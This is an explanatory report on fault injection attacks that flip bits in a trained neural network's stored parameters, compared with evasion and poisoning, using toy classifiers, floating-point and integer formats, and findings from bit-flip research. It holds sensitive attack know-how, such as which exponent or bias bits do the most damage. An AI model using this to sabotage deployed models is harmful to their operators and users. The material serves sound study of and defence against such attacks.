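# Fault injection attacks on neural network parameters, compared with evasion and poisoning

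## What do evasion, poisoning and fault injection each change?

A neural network uses adjustable numbers called parameters to compute an output, such as the name of an object, from an input, such as a photograph of it. Training sets the parameters, and the network then uses the same ones for every input. An attacker who wants the network to give wrong answers can interfere in several places. An evasion attack alters the input when the network is in use. A poisoning attack alters the training data, so that the network learns wrong parameters. A fault injection attack deliberately causes hardware errors, and this report covers attacks in which those errors alter a trained network's parameters in memory.

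Attackers used fault injection on cryptographic chips before they used it on neural networks. A well-timed error in such a chip can reveal the secret key after a few encryptions, or let a thief skip the PIN check on a smartcard (Breier, Hou and colleagues, *DeepLaser*, 2018). Two claims recur in the literature on fault injection in machine learning: that parameters are harder to attack than inputs, and that an attack on them is harder to notice. How far either claim holds depends a good deal on what each attack changes and how long the change lasts.

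### Parameters, training and gradients

A network is usually written as f(x; θ), where x is the input (for an image, its pixel values) and θ (theta) is the set of all its parameters. The semicolon separates the input, which changes with each use, from the parameters, which stay the same.

The network f computes its output in layers. A typical layer takes the numbers x′ from the previous layer and computes Wx′ + b. The entries of W, called weights, multiply the incoming numbers, and the entries of b, called biases, are added to the result. Between layers the network applies a fixed activation function, such as ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. In a classifier, the last layer produces a raw score for each class, called a logit. Softmax then converts the logits z into probabilities by dividing each exp(zᵢ) by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all classes. Softmax preserves the order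 of the logits, so the classifier picks the class with the largest one, and an attacker has to change which logit is largest to cause an error.

Training uses labelled examples and a loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs get further from the labels. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. The training program repeatedly adjusts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Once the results are good enough, the developers freeze the parameters θ and deploy the model. Running the frozen model on new inputs is called inference. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call these two periods the training stage and the deployment stage in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

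Gradients are useful to attackers too. Nothing obliges anyone to take the slope with respect to the parameters. An attacker can hold θ fixed, take the slope with respect to the input, and read off which way to push each pixel. The fast gradient sign method, one of the evasion attacks that Khalid, Hanif and Shafique (2021), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks*, describe, does this in a single step:

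x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

L is the loss for the correct label, ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the input, and ε is a small number that keeps the change hard to see. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) applies the same method to parameters. It holds the input fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the stored bits of the weights. Because a bit can only flip from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, while a pixel can change by any small amount, the attacker only has to choose which bits to flip.

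Computing either gradient exactly requires knowing θ. A white-box attacker knows both the architecture, meaning the arrangement of layers, and the parameter values, while a black-box attacker sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Vassilev and colleagues' definition of white-box attacks also includes knowledge of the training data, but Rakin and colleagues call their attack white-box even though the attacker has no access to the training data, the training algorithm or its settings. Their attacker does need a small batch of test images, 128 or 256 by default, but not the true labels, because the outputs of the undamaged network serve as the reference.

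### The three attacks in one notation

Evasion changes the input x to x′ without changing the model's parameters θ, so that f(x′; θ) gives the wrong answer. Poisoning changes the training set D to D′, so training produces parameters θ′ instead of θ, and f(x; θ′) is wrong on inputs that the attacker may never have modified. Fault injection adds δ directly to the parameters, so the model computes f(x; θ + δ).

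| | Evasion | Poisoning | Fault injection on parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | An input, x to x′ | The training data, D to D′, and through it θ | The stored parameters, θ to θ + δ |
| When | At inference | Before or during training | After training, while the parameters are in memory |
| Access the attack needs | Control over an input; for the strongest versions, knowledge of θ | A way to add or alter training examples | A way to cause errors in the memory that holds θ; usually also knowledge of θ |
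| How long the effect lasts | For the altered input only | For as long as anyone uses the model trained on D′ | Until someone reloads the parameters from a clean copy |
| Inputs the attacker did not alter | Keep their answers | May change | May change |

The last row shows the deepest difference between evasion and the other two. Evasion modifies inputs and leaves the model unchanged, so it has no effect on ordinary samples, as Bai, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits*. Even a universal perturbation, a single pattern of noise that fools a model on many different images, affects only the images it is added to.

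Rakin and colleagues point out that evasion can reduce a model's accuracy to 0% because the attacker tailors a separate change to each image. Their own attack on the weights could reduce accuracy only to about 10% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. That is the level of random guessing. The model uses the same damaged parameters for every image, so it still classifies some correctly by chance.

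Poisoning requires earlier access than evasion or fault injection. One common kind plants a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until an input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. The attacker must put the trigger into some training examples and later into the trained model's inputs. Vassilev and colleagues identify backdoor poisoning as the only kind of attack in the literature that requires control of both training and test data.

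For fault injection, "access" means both being able to reach the memory and knowing what to change there, and an attacker can have much more of one than the other. In the threat model of *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025), the attacker can write to the stored parameters but has no data of any kind and never runs the model. Most attack designs assume more. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) compared their method, which needs only the architecture, with eight earlier attacks on parameters, which all need at least some of the weights. In tests that assumed the faults land where the attacker wants them, their method brought each of ten models down to chance accuracy in at least 81.5% of runs. This ruins the whole model, and an attacker who wants one particular wrong answer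 would still have to know much more.

Software normally loads a deployed model's weights from disk into memory once and then reads the memory copy for each inference. A weight corrupted in memory therefore stays wrong for every later input until someone reloads the model or resets the device, while the file on disk remains intact, as Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues observe in *FATCAT* (2026). Reloading does not repair a poisoned model, because the file itself contains the wrong parameters.

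Terminology in this field is not settled. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) uses "fault injection attack" for temporary or permanent hardware errors in weights or activations, the intermediate values a network computes between input and output. It notes that specialists in adversarial learning would call a misclassification caused by such a fault "evasion". Distinguishing weights from activations is useful because a weight is stored in the model and has the same value for every input, while an activation's value changes with the input. The effect of corrupting an activation therefore depends on the input as well as the location, as *TreeFI* (2026) explains in describing how to simulate both kinds of fault.

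### A classifier with one parameter

A classifier with one parameter, the bias b, is small enough to attack by hand. Its input is a number s, its score is s + b, and it outputs "class P" when the score is positive and "class N" otherwise. Training places the boundary halfway between the two class means by setting b to minus their midpoint. With P examples at 1 and 3 and N examples at −1 and −3, the means are 2 and −2, so the midpoint is 0 and b = 0. The classifier gets all four examples right.

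Now an attacker wants the input 1, which belongs to P, to come out as N.

An evasion attacker lowers the input from 1 to −0.2, which changes the score to −0.2 and the answer to N. The parameter stays at 0, so anyone else who submits a 1 still gets P.

By poisoning, the attacker slips an extra example into the training set, at 9, with the label N. The mean of the N examples becomes (−1 − 3 + 9) / 3, or about 1.67. The midpoint between 1.67 and 2 is about 1.83, so training sets b to −1.83. An unaltered input of 1 now scores −0.83 and comes out as N. So does every other input between 0 and 1.83, whether or not the attacker cares about it. (The poisoned example itself scores about 7.17, so the finished classifier puts it in P, against its own label. It did its work by dragging the mean.)

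In fault injection, the attacker lets training finish normally with b = 0 and then changes the stored value to −2. The model now gives the input 1 a score of −1 and labels it N, as it does every other input above 0 and up to 2. The training data contain nothing unusual.

If the poisoner had placed the extra example at 10 instead of 9, the N mean would have been 2, the midpoint 2, and the trained bias −2. The classifier would then be identical to the one with the fault, so nobody could tell from b alone which attack had taken place. However, poisoning leaves an odd example in the training set, while the fault makes the value in memory differ from the value that the developers saved.

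For a single input, evasion and the fault are also similar. Subtracting 1.2 from either the input or the bias gives a score of −0.2. However, the change to the bias also applies to everyone else's inputs.

The example makes the attack easier than it would be in practice. It has only one parameter, so the attacker doesn't have to search for which one to change. A real attacker also can't simply set the parameter to −2, because memory stores it as bits and the attacker can only produce the values that result from flipping whichever bits can be flipped.

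### Where the three-way division comes from

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2017) presented the idea in *Fault injection attack on deep neural network* at ICCAD, a conference on the computer-aided design of chips. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Fault Sneaking Attack*, credit them with proposing it first. One of the two methods from Liu's group, the single bias attack, changes one bias, roughly as the fault in the example above does. In 2018, Breier and colleagues knew of only one earlier description of fault injection on neural networks, very probably the one by Liu's group. It was a white-box attack that its inventors had simulated in software. Breier's team tested the idea on hardware by firing a laser at a microcontroller while it computed activation functions. The laser made the microcontroller skip individual instructions, which was enough to produce wrong classifications.

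Research on fault injection attacks against neural network parameters started late compared with research on evasion, which was well under way in image recognition by 2014. Rakin and colleagues suggest two reasons. People widely believed that neural networks tolerate small variations in their parameters, and the networks ran on powerful machines with their own protections for data integrity, so tampering with parameters looked like a matter for ordinary computer security. Evasion research then weakened the general confidence in robustness, and compression techniques moved networks onto phones and other small devices that often lack such protections.

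Zhao and colleagues distinguished these three types of attack in 2019. In their scheme, evasion attacks perturb input images at test time, poisoning attacks manipulate training data to produce badly trained models, and fault injection attacks modify the parameters so that the model gives certain images labels of the attacker's choice. Breier's laser experiment, one of the two works they cite for the third definition, fits it poorly because it disturbed the computation and left the stored parameters unchanged. The definition also excludes attacks like that of Rakin and colleagues, which aim to wreck the model rather than redirect chosen images. It is more useful to define the category by what the attacker alters, whatever the purpose.

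Zhao and colleagues also sort the three attacks into two families by what they perturb. Evasion perturbs the input space, while poisoning and fault injection perturb the parameter space. Both of the latter end with a model whose parameters differ from what they should have been, as in the version of the toy example with the extra point at 10. This grouping is based on the end state. If the attacks are grouped by timing instead, fault injection belongs with evasion, because both target a model that has already been trained. Bai and colleagues compare evasion, backdoors and attacks on weights, and place them at inference, training and deployment respectively. NIST's taxonomy leaves attacks on the platform that runs a model to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies.

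In the same 2019 paper, Zhao and colleagues call perturbing the parameters "a more challenging task" than perturbing the input images, for two reasons. First, changing the parameters affects all inputs, while changing one input does not affect how the others are classified. Second, a network usually has far more parameters than an image has pixels. In their network for handwritten digits, the three fully connected layers alone hold 247,210 parameters, about 315 for each of the 784 pixels in an image.

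Both observations are correct, but it is less clear whether they make the attack harder. The global effect hinders an attacker who wants to keep the model's outputs on other inputs unchanged, as Zhao and colleagues do, but not one who wants the model to fail. A large number of parameters gives the attacker more to search through but also more places where a change might work, and the attacker can ignore most of them. After some trials, Zhao and colleagues restricted their attack to the last layer, which has 2,010 parameters.

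Both reasons concern how to calculate which parameters to change, not how to reach them in memory. Zhao and colleagues assume an attacker who knows where every parameter sits in memory and can set any of them to any valid value because, they argue, lasers and Rowhammer can already flip bits precisely. Rowhammer flips bits in a memory row by repeatedly activating nearby rows. Khalid and colleagues argue that in most practical cases an attacker will find it very challenging to manipulate a network's input, because access to the system is limited, while the spread of processors and sensors into exposed places makes physical faults easier to cause.

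Bai and colleagues argue that an attack on the weights is difficult for the service provider and the user to notice, because it happens only after deployment and neither modifies the training data nor controls the training process. That argument is fair for defenders who inspect the data or supervise the training, but it doesn't apply to a defender who compares the parameters in memory with the saved copy.

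## Why does changing one parameter affect every input?

A network computes f(x; θ) with the same parameters θ for every input x. If an attacker changes θ to θ + δ, δ therefore enters the calculation for every input, whereas changing one input x to x + v affects only the calculation for that input. Zhao and colleagues called this the "global effect" of a parameter change and gave it as their first reason for calling parameters harder to attack than inputs.

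Gradients give the approximate size of the effect. Let f stand for a single output, such as one logit, and let g(x) be the gradient of that output with respect to the parameters at the input x. For a small δ,

f(x; θ + δ) ≈ f(x; θ) + g(x) · δ

The dot means that each parameter's change is multiplied by its slope and the products are added up. When only one parameter changes, by an amount d, the output changes by about d times that parameter's slope. The amount d is the same for every input, but the slope depends on the input. A fault therefore "affects every input" in the sense that it can affect any of them. It can raise a logit a lot for one photograph, lower it slightly for another and leave it unchanged for a third.

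For large changes the slope is only a rough guide, and memory faults can be large. But δ enters every calculation whatever its size.

Altering weights instead of inputs also changes the attacker's task. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), which is about training classifiers to resist evasion, describes an altered input as a "local" worst case because the attacker raises the loss on only one example. Altered weights can produce a "global" worst case, the highest loss over many examples together, but the attacker must find a single weight change δ that raises the loss on all of them.

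### Which outputs move and which answers change

In the one-parameter classifier, the score is s + b, and the answer is P when the score is positive. The slope of the score with respect to b is 1 for every input, so the gradient formula is exact in this case. The table shows the scores and answers for the four training examples after training (b = 0) and after each of two faults.

| Input | Correct class | b = 0 | b = −2 | b = −4 |
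|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | P | 3, P | 1, P | −1, N |
| 1 | P | 1, P | −1, N | −3, N |
| −1 | N | −1, N | −3, N | −5, N |
| −3 | N | −3, N | −5, N | −7, N |

Setting b to −2 lowers all four scores by 2 but changes only one answer. Setting it to −4 puts all four examples in class N, which makes two of the answers wrong. The reach of a fault is the set of inputs whose output scores change, and its harm is the set of inputs whose answers change. Both faults reach all four examples, but the first harms one and the second harms two.

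Whether a fault changes the model's prediction for an input depends on the margin, the gap between the highest logit and the second highest. A fault that moves one logit by less than the margin doesn't change the prediction. A fault can even affect the logits for every input without changing any predictions. If a fault could add the same number to every bias in the last layer, all the logits would shift by the same amount, and neither the ranking of the classes nor the softmax probabilities would change.

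The table also shows that affecting every input limits the attacker. Lowering b makes the P examples wrong, but it pushes −1 and −3 deeper into N, their correct class. At most two of the four examples can be wrong for any value of b, so accuracy can't fall below 50%, which is chance level for two equal classes. An evasion attacker picks a new change for each input and can make all four wrong.

This looks like the accuracy floor of about 10% that Rakin and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. Shared parameters don't always impose such a floor, though. Suppose the classifier also has a weight a, so that the score is a·s + b, and training sets a to 1. A fault that changes a to −1 makes all four answers wrong. A large network may not contain a single weight with this effect.

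*Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2021) analyses the same conflict for inputs. In adversarial reprogramming, the attacker adds one fixed pattern to many inputs so that the model performs a different task. To a first approximation, the best pattern of a given maximum size changes the average loss in proportion to ‖g‖₁, where g is the average of the inputs' individual gradients and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of its entries' absolute values. If two inputs' gradients point in opposite directions, they cancel in the average and the shared pattern gains nothing from them. The paper measures this cancellation with a ratio r, which is ‖g‖₁ divided by the average of the same sum for each individual gradient. It ranges from 0, when the gradients cancel completely, to 1, when nothing cancels.

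The same algebra applies when the shared quantity is a parameter change. In the toy classifier with a standard loss, the slopes of the loss with respect to b for the two P examples cancel those for the two N examples at b = 0, so r is 0 there. Large networks should behave similarly, because training brings the average slope of the loss on the training data close to zero. A small change to a trained parameter should then have little effect on the average loss, even when it changes individual outputs. An attacker who wants to ruin the whole model has to make changes large enough that the slope no longer predicts their effect well, like the −4 in the table.

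### When a bias change equals an input change

A unit in a neural network computes one weighted sum and passes it through the activation function. Its bias is a weight on an input that never varies. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) puts an extra 1 in front of the input vector, so that the bias becomes the weight that multiplies this 1. *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (2024) likewise treats biases as constant inputs to the network's units. A fault that changes a bias by d therefore moves its unit's sum by d for every input, whereas the same change to an ordinary weight moves the sum by d times the incoming number, which may be large, small or zero.

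In the first layer, a change of bias can be exactly the same as a change of input:

W(x + v) + b = Wx + (b + Wv)

The left side adds v to the input, while the right side leaves the input intact and adds Wv to the bias. The two sides are equal for every x, so the first layer produces the same numbers either way, and so does the rest of the network. A fault that adds Wv to the first-layer bias therefore has the same effect as adding v to every input. In the toy example, setting b to −2 is the same as subtracting 2 from every input.

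Evasion researchers have also studied single changes that affect many inputs. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for one faint pattern v that makes a classifier change its label for most natural images. Their algorithm goes through a sample of images one at a time. If the current v doesn't change an image's label, the algorithm adds to v the smallest change that would move that image into another class, then brings v back within a size limit.

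In one experiment, the pattern could change each pixel value by at most 10, while the largest value in an image averaged about 250. Patterns computed from 10,000 training images changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 other images, depending on which of six networks the team attacked. For one of these networks, GoogLeNet, a pattern computed from only 500 images changed more than 30% of the labels. The networks assigned most of the altered images to a few "dominant" classes, much as the toy inputs end up in N when b falls. The team suspects that these classes occupy large regions of the space of images.

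A universal perturbation, a single pattern applied to every input, is still evasion because it leaves the stored parameters intact, but that distinction matters less when the attacker controls the machine. *Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (Sadi, Talukder and colleagues, 2021) simulated an attack that combined one such pattern with every image inside the accelerator, the chip that runs the network. One pattern changed between 84.2% and 90.8% of the labels across four networks. The first layer's response to an image plus a pattern is the sum of its responses to each, so the pattern contributes the same amount every time, as a bias would.

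Adding a constant can do more than push answers towards one class. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) placed small pictures of squares inside a fixed frame of computed pixels and gave the result to six networks trained to recognise objects. After the attackers matched ten of the object labels to the numbers one to ten, the networks counted the squares correctly in 97.6% to 99.99% of pictures. They write that the frame is "equivalent simply to a first layer bias". They explain that this wouldn't work in a linear model, because there a constant can favour one class over another but can't alter how the model processes the rest of the input. When there are activation functions between the layers, the constant helps determine which units respond to which pictures.

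Many bias changes can't be reproduced by changing the input. An input change v reproduces a first-layer bias change Δb when Wv = Δb, where W is the layer's weight matrix, but this equation may have no solution. For example, if two first-layer units each receive the single number s with a weight of 1, changing s by v changes both sums by v. No input change can then reproduce a fault that alters only one of the two biases. Even when a solution exists, it may require pixel values that an image can't have.

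To imitate a change to a bias in a later layer, v would have to shift the numbers entering that layer by the same amount for every x, and the activation functions between the input and that layer generally prevent this. Wen and Itti (2019), in *Adversarial Training*, stored perturbations in the biases of a network's last few layers as a defence against evasion. They describe these perturbations as cancelling the ones in the attacker's images, and write the two as terms of a single sum. That sum is an analogy rather than an identity like the one above, because one perturbation is added to pixels and the other is added several layers later.

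No single change to the inputs is equivalent to a change in the weights. If the first layer's weights change from W to W + ΔW, its output for an input x moves by ΔW·x, which varies with x. Altering an image could often imitate the fault on that image, but the next image would need a different alteration.

### One weight, many positions

The networks usually used for images also share parameters within a single input. A convolutional layer applies a filter, a small grid of weights, at one position after another. At each position it multiplies the pixels under the filter by the weights, sums the products and adds a bias. The results from one filter at all positions form a channel. On an image of 32 by 32 pixels, a filter that moves one pixel at a time and covers every position produces 1,024 results, all with the same few weights and the same bias. A fully connected layer, by contrast, uses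 each of its weights once per image.

A row of four pixels is enough to see the consequence. Let the pixels be 5, 5, 9, 9 and the filter be (−1, 1), which subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. The results are 0, 4, 0, so the filter detects the edge in the middle. Now three things can go wrong:

- If the first pixel changes from 5 to 6, the results are −1, 4, 0. One result moves, because only one position of the filter covers that pixel.
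- If the second weight changes from 1 to 2, the results are 5, 13, 9. All three move, by different amounts, and the filter now responds strongly where there is no edge.
- If the bias changes from 0 to 3, the results are 3, 7, 3. All three move by the same amount.

A large enough bias fault removes the edge entirely, although the one in this example looks the mildest of these faults because the edge still stands out by 4. Abumandour and colleagues note that quantized models, which store most weights in few bits, also clip each result to a fixed range. A flip in one of the bias's most significant bits can push the whole channel to a limit of that range on every input. The channel then holds the same number at every position, whatever the picture shows, so it gives later layers no information about the image.

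This sharing also limits the equivalence between biases and universal perturbations. A convolutional layer normally stores one bias per channel, so a fault in that bias adds the same number at every position, whereas a patterned v adds different numbers at different positions. Reproducing the effect of the frame that Elsayed and colleagues used would therefore require a separate bias value for each position, which ordinary convolutional layers don't have. A uniform tint acts like a change to the stored biases, except near the image's borders. But a tint has only three adjustable numbers, for red, green and blue, while a first layer commonly has dozens of biases.

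### Parameters behind inactive units

Some parameters have no effect on the network's output for some inputs. A ReLU unit outputs zero whenever its sum is negative, and the next layer multiplies that zero by a weight. Changing that weight has no effect for such an input, because the product is still zero.

To give the toy classifier such a unit, let its score be

s + b + w · max(0, s − 5)

with b = 0 and w = 0. The new unit is inactive for every input up to 5, including all four training examples. A fault now sets w to −8. The input 6 used to score 6 and belong to P. It now scores 6 − 8 × 1 = −2 and comes out as N. The four original inputs keep exactly the scores they had, so anyone who tests the damaged model on the training examples will find nothing wrong.

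Here too, the fault affects more inputs than it harms. It changes the score of every input above 5, but it changes the answer only for inputs of about 5.71 or more. For example, an input of 5.5 stays in P even though its score drops from 5.5 to 1.5.

The number 5 inside the unit is a parameter too (strictly, the bias is −5). An inactive unit protects an input only against faults too small to activate it. With w at −8, changing the 5 to 4 still has no effect on the four original inputs, because the largest of them is 3 and the unit stays inactive. Changing the 5 to 0 activates the unit for the inputs 1 and 3, and their scores fall to −7 and −21. These drops could not have been predicted from the score's slope with respect to that parameter, which was exactly zero for both inputs before the change.

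Changes to several parameters can also cancel out. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* notes that a ReLU network computes the same function if someone multiplies the weights in one layer by 10 and divides those in the next by 10. (Any biases in the first of the two layers must also be multiplied by 10.) Here δ is huge, but the output doesn't change for any input. Random faults are very unlikely to produce such a δ, but the example shows that the size of δ alone is a poor measure of the damage.

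Between no effect and full effect there are many degrees, and related inputs tend to move together. He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, asked how far one training step on an input x changes the output for another input x′. A training step is a parameter change in the direction of g(x), so by the gradient formula the output at x′ moves in proportion to g(x′) · g(x). For a two-layer ReLU network with random weights, and under some further conditions, they derived the movement at x′ as a fraction of the movement at x:

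(x · x′ + 1) / (‖x‖² + 1) × (units active for both inputs) / (units active for x)

Here ‖x‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in x. A linear network has only the first factor. The second factor shrinks as the two inputs activate fewer of the same units. The 1 in the numerator comes from the biases and doesn't shrink when the inputs have less in common.

He and Su also trained networks on artificial data and measured how the distance between two inputs correlated with how much a training step on one changed the network's output for the other. In two ReLU networks the correlations were −0.97 and −0.92, so the output changed much less for distant inputs. In linear networks of the same sizes they were −0.48 and −0.14. Memory faults affect inputs unevenly for the same reason, and attackers who want to affect only certain inputs can use this. The correlations don't apply directly to memory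 faults, though, because a training step makes small changes to many parameters in a direction chosen for one input, while a fault makes a few changes that may be large.

### How far does one change spread?

Theory on altered weights came later than theory on altered inputs. In 2021, *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* still called a theoretical account of robustness to weight changes "elusive". That same year, Tsai, Hsu and colleagues derived upper bounds for both kinds of change in networks without biases in *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*.

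Suppose an attacker can change every weight in the second layer by up to ε. Each sum in that layer then moves by at most ε · ‖z‖₁, where z is the first layer's output and ‖z‖₁ is the sum of its absolute values. Even for the same fault, this limit is larger for inputs that activate the first layer more strongly, and it is zero for inputs that leave that layer inactive. If the attacker instead changes every pixel by up to ε, each first-layer sum moves by at most ε times the largest total of absolute weights in any row of W, whatever the image. In both cases, each later layer can multiply the error by up to its own largest row total. These limits are worst cases and may be far larger than the changes that occur in practice.

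Abumandour and colleagues measured the spread directly. They flipped one random bit at a time in four image or audio networks and four language models, and recorded what they call activation change coverage. For one input, this is the share of the network's intermediate activations that change by more than a set proportion:

coverage(x) = (number of activations i with |aᵢ′ − aᵢ| / (|aᵢ| + ε) > τ) / N

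Here aᵢ is the i-th activation in the intact model, aᵢ′ is the same activation after the flip, and N is the number of activations measured. The threshold τ was 10%, and ε in this formula is a tiny constant that avoids division by zero. Coverage measures how widely a fault spreads inside the network for a given input, not how many inputs the fault affects.

They compared flips in the quantized weights with flips in the few small groups of parameters, such as biases, that quantized models keep at higher precision. For ResNet18, an image classifier with 95.9% accuracy when intact, the medians were:

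| One random flip in | Activation change coverage | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| High-precision parameters | 0.54 | 75 percentage points |
| Quantized weights | 0.01 | 0 percentage points |

The network uses both kinds of parameter on every input, and a convolution reuses both across the whole image. This reuse alone can't explain the difference between the two kinds, because a typical flip in the quantized weights changed only 1% of the activations and did not reduce accuracy. The two kinds also differ in number format, which determines how far one flip can move a value, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of format from that of the parameters' different roles in the network.

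Bit flips in high-precision values tended to do more damage when they changed more activations in every model except DS-CNN, a small speech network where nearly all such flips were close to catastrophic. The link was unreliable among quantized weights, where the few flips that did serious damage weren't consistently the ones that changed the most activations.

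## How can a few flipped bits ruin a network?

How much a flipped bit changes a parameter depends on the bit's place value, which depends on the number format. In one common format a single flip can multiply a weight by 65,536, while in another it can't push the weight much beyond the largest one already in its layer. Researchers trying to ruin whole networks found the first kind of format easy to attack, then had to work out which bits to flip in the second.

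### What one flip does to a stored number

Networks usually train with floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation in base 2. A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit s, eight exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. If the exponent bits spell the whole number e and the mantissa bits spell m, the value is

(−1)ˢ × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + m / 2²³)

The mantissa gives the digits and the exponent gives the scale. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit changes the value by at most about one part in eight million, and flipping the sign bit turns 0.5 into −0.5. The top exponent bit adds 128 to e, so changing it from 0 to 1 multiplies the value by 2¹²⁸. For 0.5, the flip raises e from 126 to 254, and the parameter becomes 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. For numbers from 1 up to but not including 2, the flip gives e = 255, which the format reserves for infinity and "not a number". Either one tends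 to spread through every later calculation.

The standard 16-bit format has only five exponent bits. The top one counts for 16, so flipping it from 0 to 1 multiplies the value by 2¹⁶ and turns 0.05 into about 3,277. Many language models instead use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps all eight exponent bits of the 32-bit format but has only seven mantissa bits. Flipping its top exponent bit changes a value by the same factor as in the 32-bit format.

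The direction of the flip matters too. Nearly all trained weights are smaller than 2 in size, so their top exponent bit is 0 and can only flip to 1, which enlarges the weight. In 32-bit numbers between about 0.00003 and 2, the next three exponent bits are already 1, so flipping one of them shrinks the weight, often to almost nothing. This rarely hurts the network. Developers routinely delete small weights to save memory and lose little accuracy.

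Quantization replaces floating-point weights with small integers, which take less memory and allow faster arithmetic. In the version that Rakin and colleagues attacked, each layer divides its largest weight by 127 to get a step size, then rounds every weight to a whole number of steps. Memory stores that number in eight bits. The top bit counts for −128 and the others for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Flipping the top bit of 3, stored as 00000011, gives 10000011, which is −128 + 3 = −125.

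| Format | Stored value | Bit that flips | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating point | 0.5 | Lowest mantissa bit | 0.500488 |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.05 | Sign bit | −0.05 |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.05 | Top exponent bit | About 3,277 |
| 32-bit floating point | 0.5 | Top exponent bit | About 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 8-bit integer | 3 | Lowest bit | 2 |
| 8-bit integer | 3 | Top bit | −125 |

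Suppose the largest weight in a layer is 0.635, so the step is 0.005. The stored 3 then represents 0.015, and the flip to −125 changes the weight to −0.625. The new value is badly wrong, but the layer already had weights of that size. In 16-bit floating point, the worst flip would turn the same 0.015 into about 983.

But quantization seldom covers every parameter. A layer that works in integers adds up many products of 8-bit weights and 8-bit activations. The total would overflow eight bits, so the hardware keeps it as a 32-bit integer and adds the bias directly to it. As Abumandour and colleagues explain, storing the bias in 32 bits on the same scale lets the layer add it without conversion and avoids a rounding error that would shift every output the same way. This takes little memory because biases are a tiny fraction of the parameters. Normalization weights in language models, which rescale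 the numbers that pass from layer to layer, are a similar exception. Official files for Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 keep these weights in 32-bit floating point even where the other weights are quantized.

Flipping one bit of a bias stored as a 32-bit integer can shift the bias by more than the largest output its layer can produce. With a weight step of 0.005 and an activation step of 0.02, one unit of the bias is worth 0.005 × 0.02 = 0.0001. If the layer's outputs also use steps of 0.02, the largest possible output is 127 × 0.02 = 2.54. Flipping bit k of the bias, counting from 0, shifts it by 0.0001 × 2ᵏ, which is more than 2.54 for 17 of the 32 bits (k = 15 to 31).

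### Trying every flip: Hong and colleagues, 2019

In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) tested how much damage a single bit flip could do to 19 image classifiers that stored their parameters as 32-bit floating-point numbers. They tried as many single flips as was practical. In eight small networks for handwritten digits, they flipped every bit of every parameter in turn and measured the accuracy each time.

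The same procedure would have taken about 942 days for VGG16, a network with 138 million parameters, so the researchers took shortcuts with the larger models. In six CIFAR-10 networks, they flipped only exponent bits and tested on a tenth of the images. In five networks for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they flipped only the top exponent bit in random samples of 20,000 parameters. The ImageNet figures are therefore estimates, and they are conservative because flips in other bits can also do harm.

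They measured damage as a relative accuracy drop, (A − A′) / A, where A is the accuracy before the flip and A′ the accuracy after. They counted a parameter as vulnerable if at least one of its bits could cause a drop of more than 10%. In 18 of the 19 networks, between 40.5% and 51% of the parameters were vulnerable, and in the other network, 99.2% were.

The one exception helps explain why about half of a network's parameters are usually vulnerable. When a flip makes a positive weight enormous, its unit produces an enormous output that overwhelms the other units. When a flip makes a negative weight enormous, the unit's sum usually becomes hugely negative and ReLU replaces it with zero, so the network loses one unit but still works without it. The exceptional network used PReLU, an activation function that lets negative values through, so its negative weights were dangerous as well. An otherwise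 identical network with ReLU had 50.2% vulnerable parameters.

Capping the activations gave more evidence for this mechanism. When Hong and colleagues limited every activation in AlexNet, an older ImageNet classifier, to at most 6, the share of vulnerable parameters fell from 47.3% to 2.8%, but the undamaged network's accuracy also fell, from 56.5% to 39.8%. When they instead capped each layer at the highest activation they had observed there, accuracy didn't drop and 5.3% of the parameters remained vulnerable. Changes that didn't limit large activations had little effect. Doubling the width of the layers hardly changed the vulnerable share, and two standard training techniques that keep weights small lowered it by at most 6.3 percentage points.

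In the five networks where the paper compared flip directions, every damaging flip changed a 0 to a 1. The abstract says that most of the 19 models have a parameter in which one flip removes more than 90% of the accuracy, but the introduction says that all 19 do. The largest reported loss from a single flip is 99.92% of VGG16's accuracy, in a simulated memory attack where the attacker could not control which bit flipped.

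Converting every layer of LeNet-5, one of the digit networks, to 8-bit integer parameters reduced the share of vulnerable parameters from 49.0% to zero.

### Progressive bit search

Rakin and colleagues, also in 2019, considered floating-point networks too easy a target. Flipping the top exponent bit of one randomly chosen weight was enough to make a 32-bit ResNet-18 malfunction. (Based on Hong and colleagues' figures, about half of such choices should work.) In an 8-bit ResNet-18, however, 100 random bit flips in the weights reduced ImageNet accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. An attacker therefore had to find the few bits that mattered, and Rakin and colleagues' progressive bit search uses gradients to find them.

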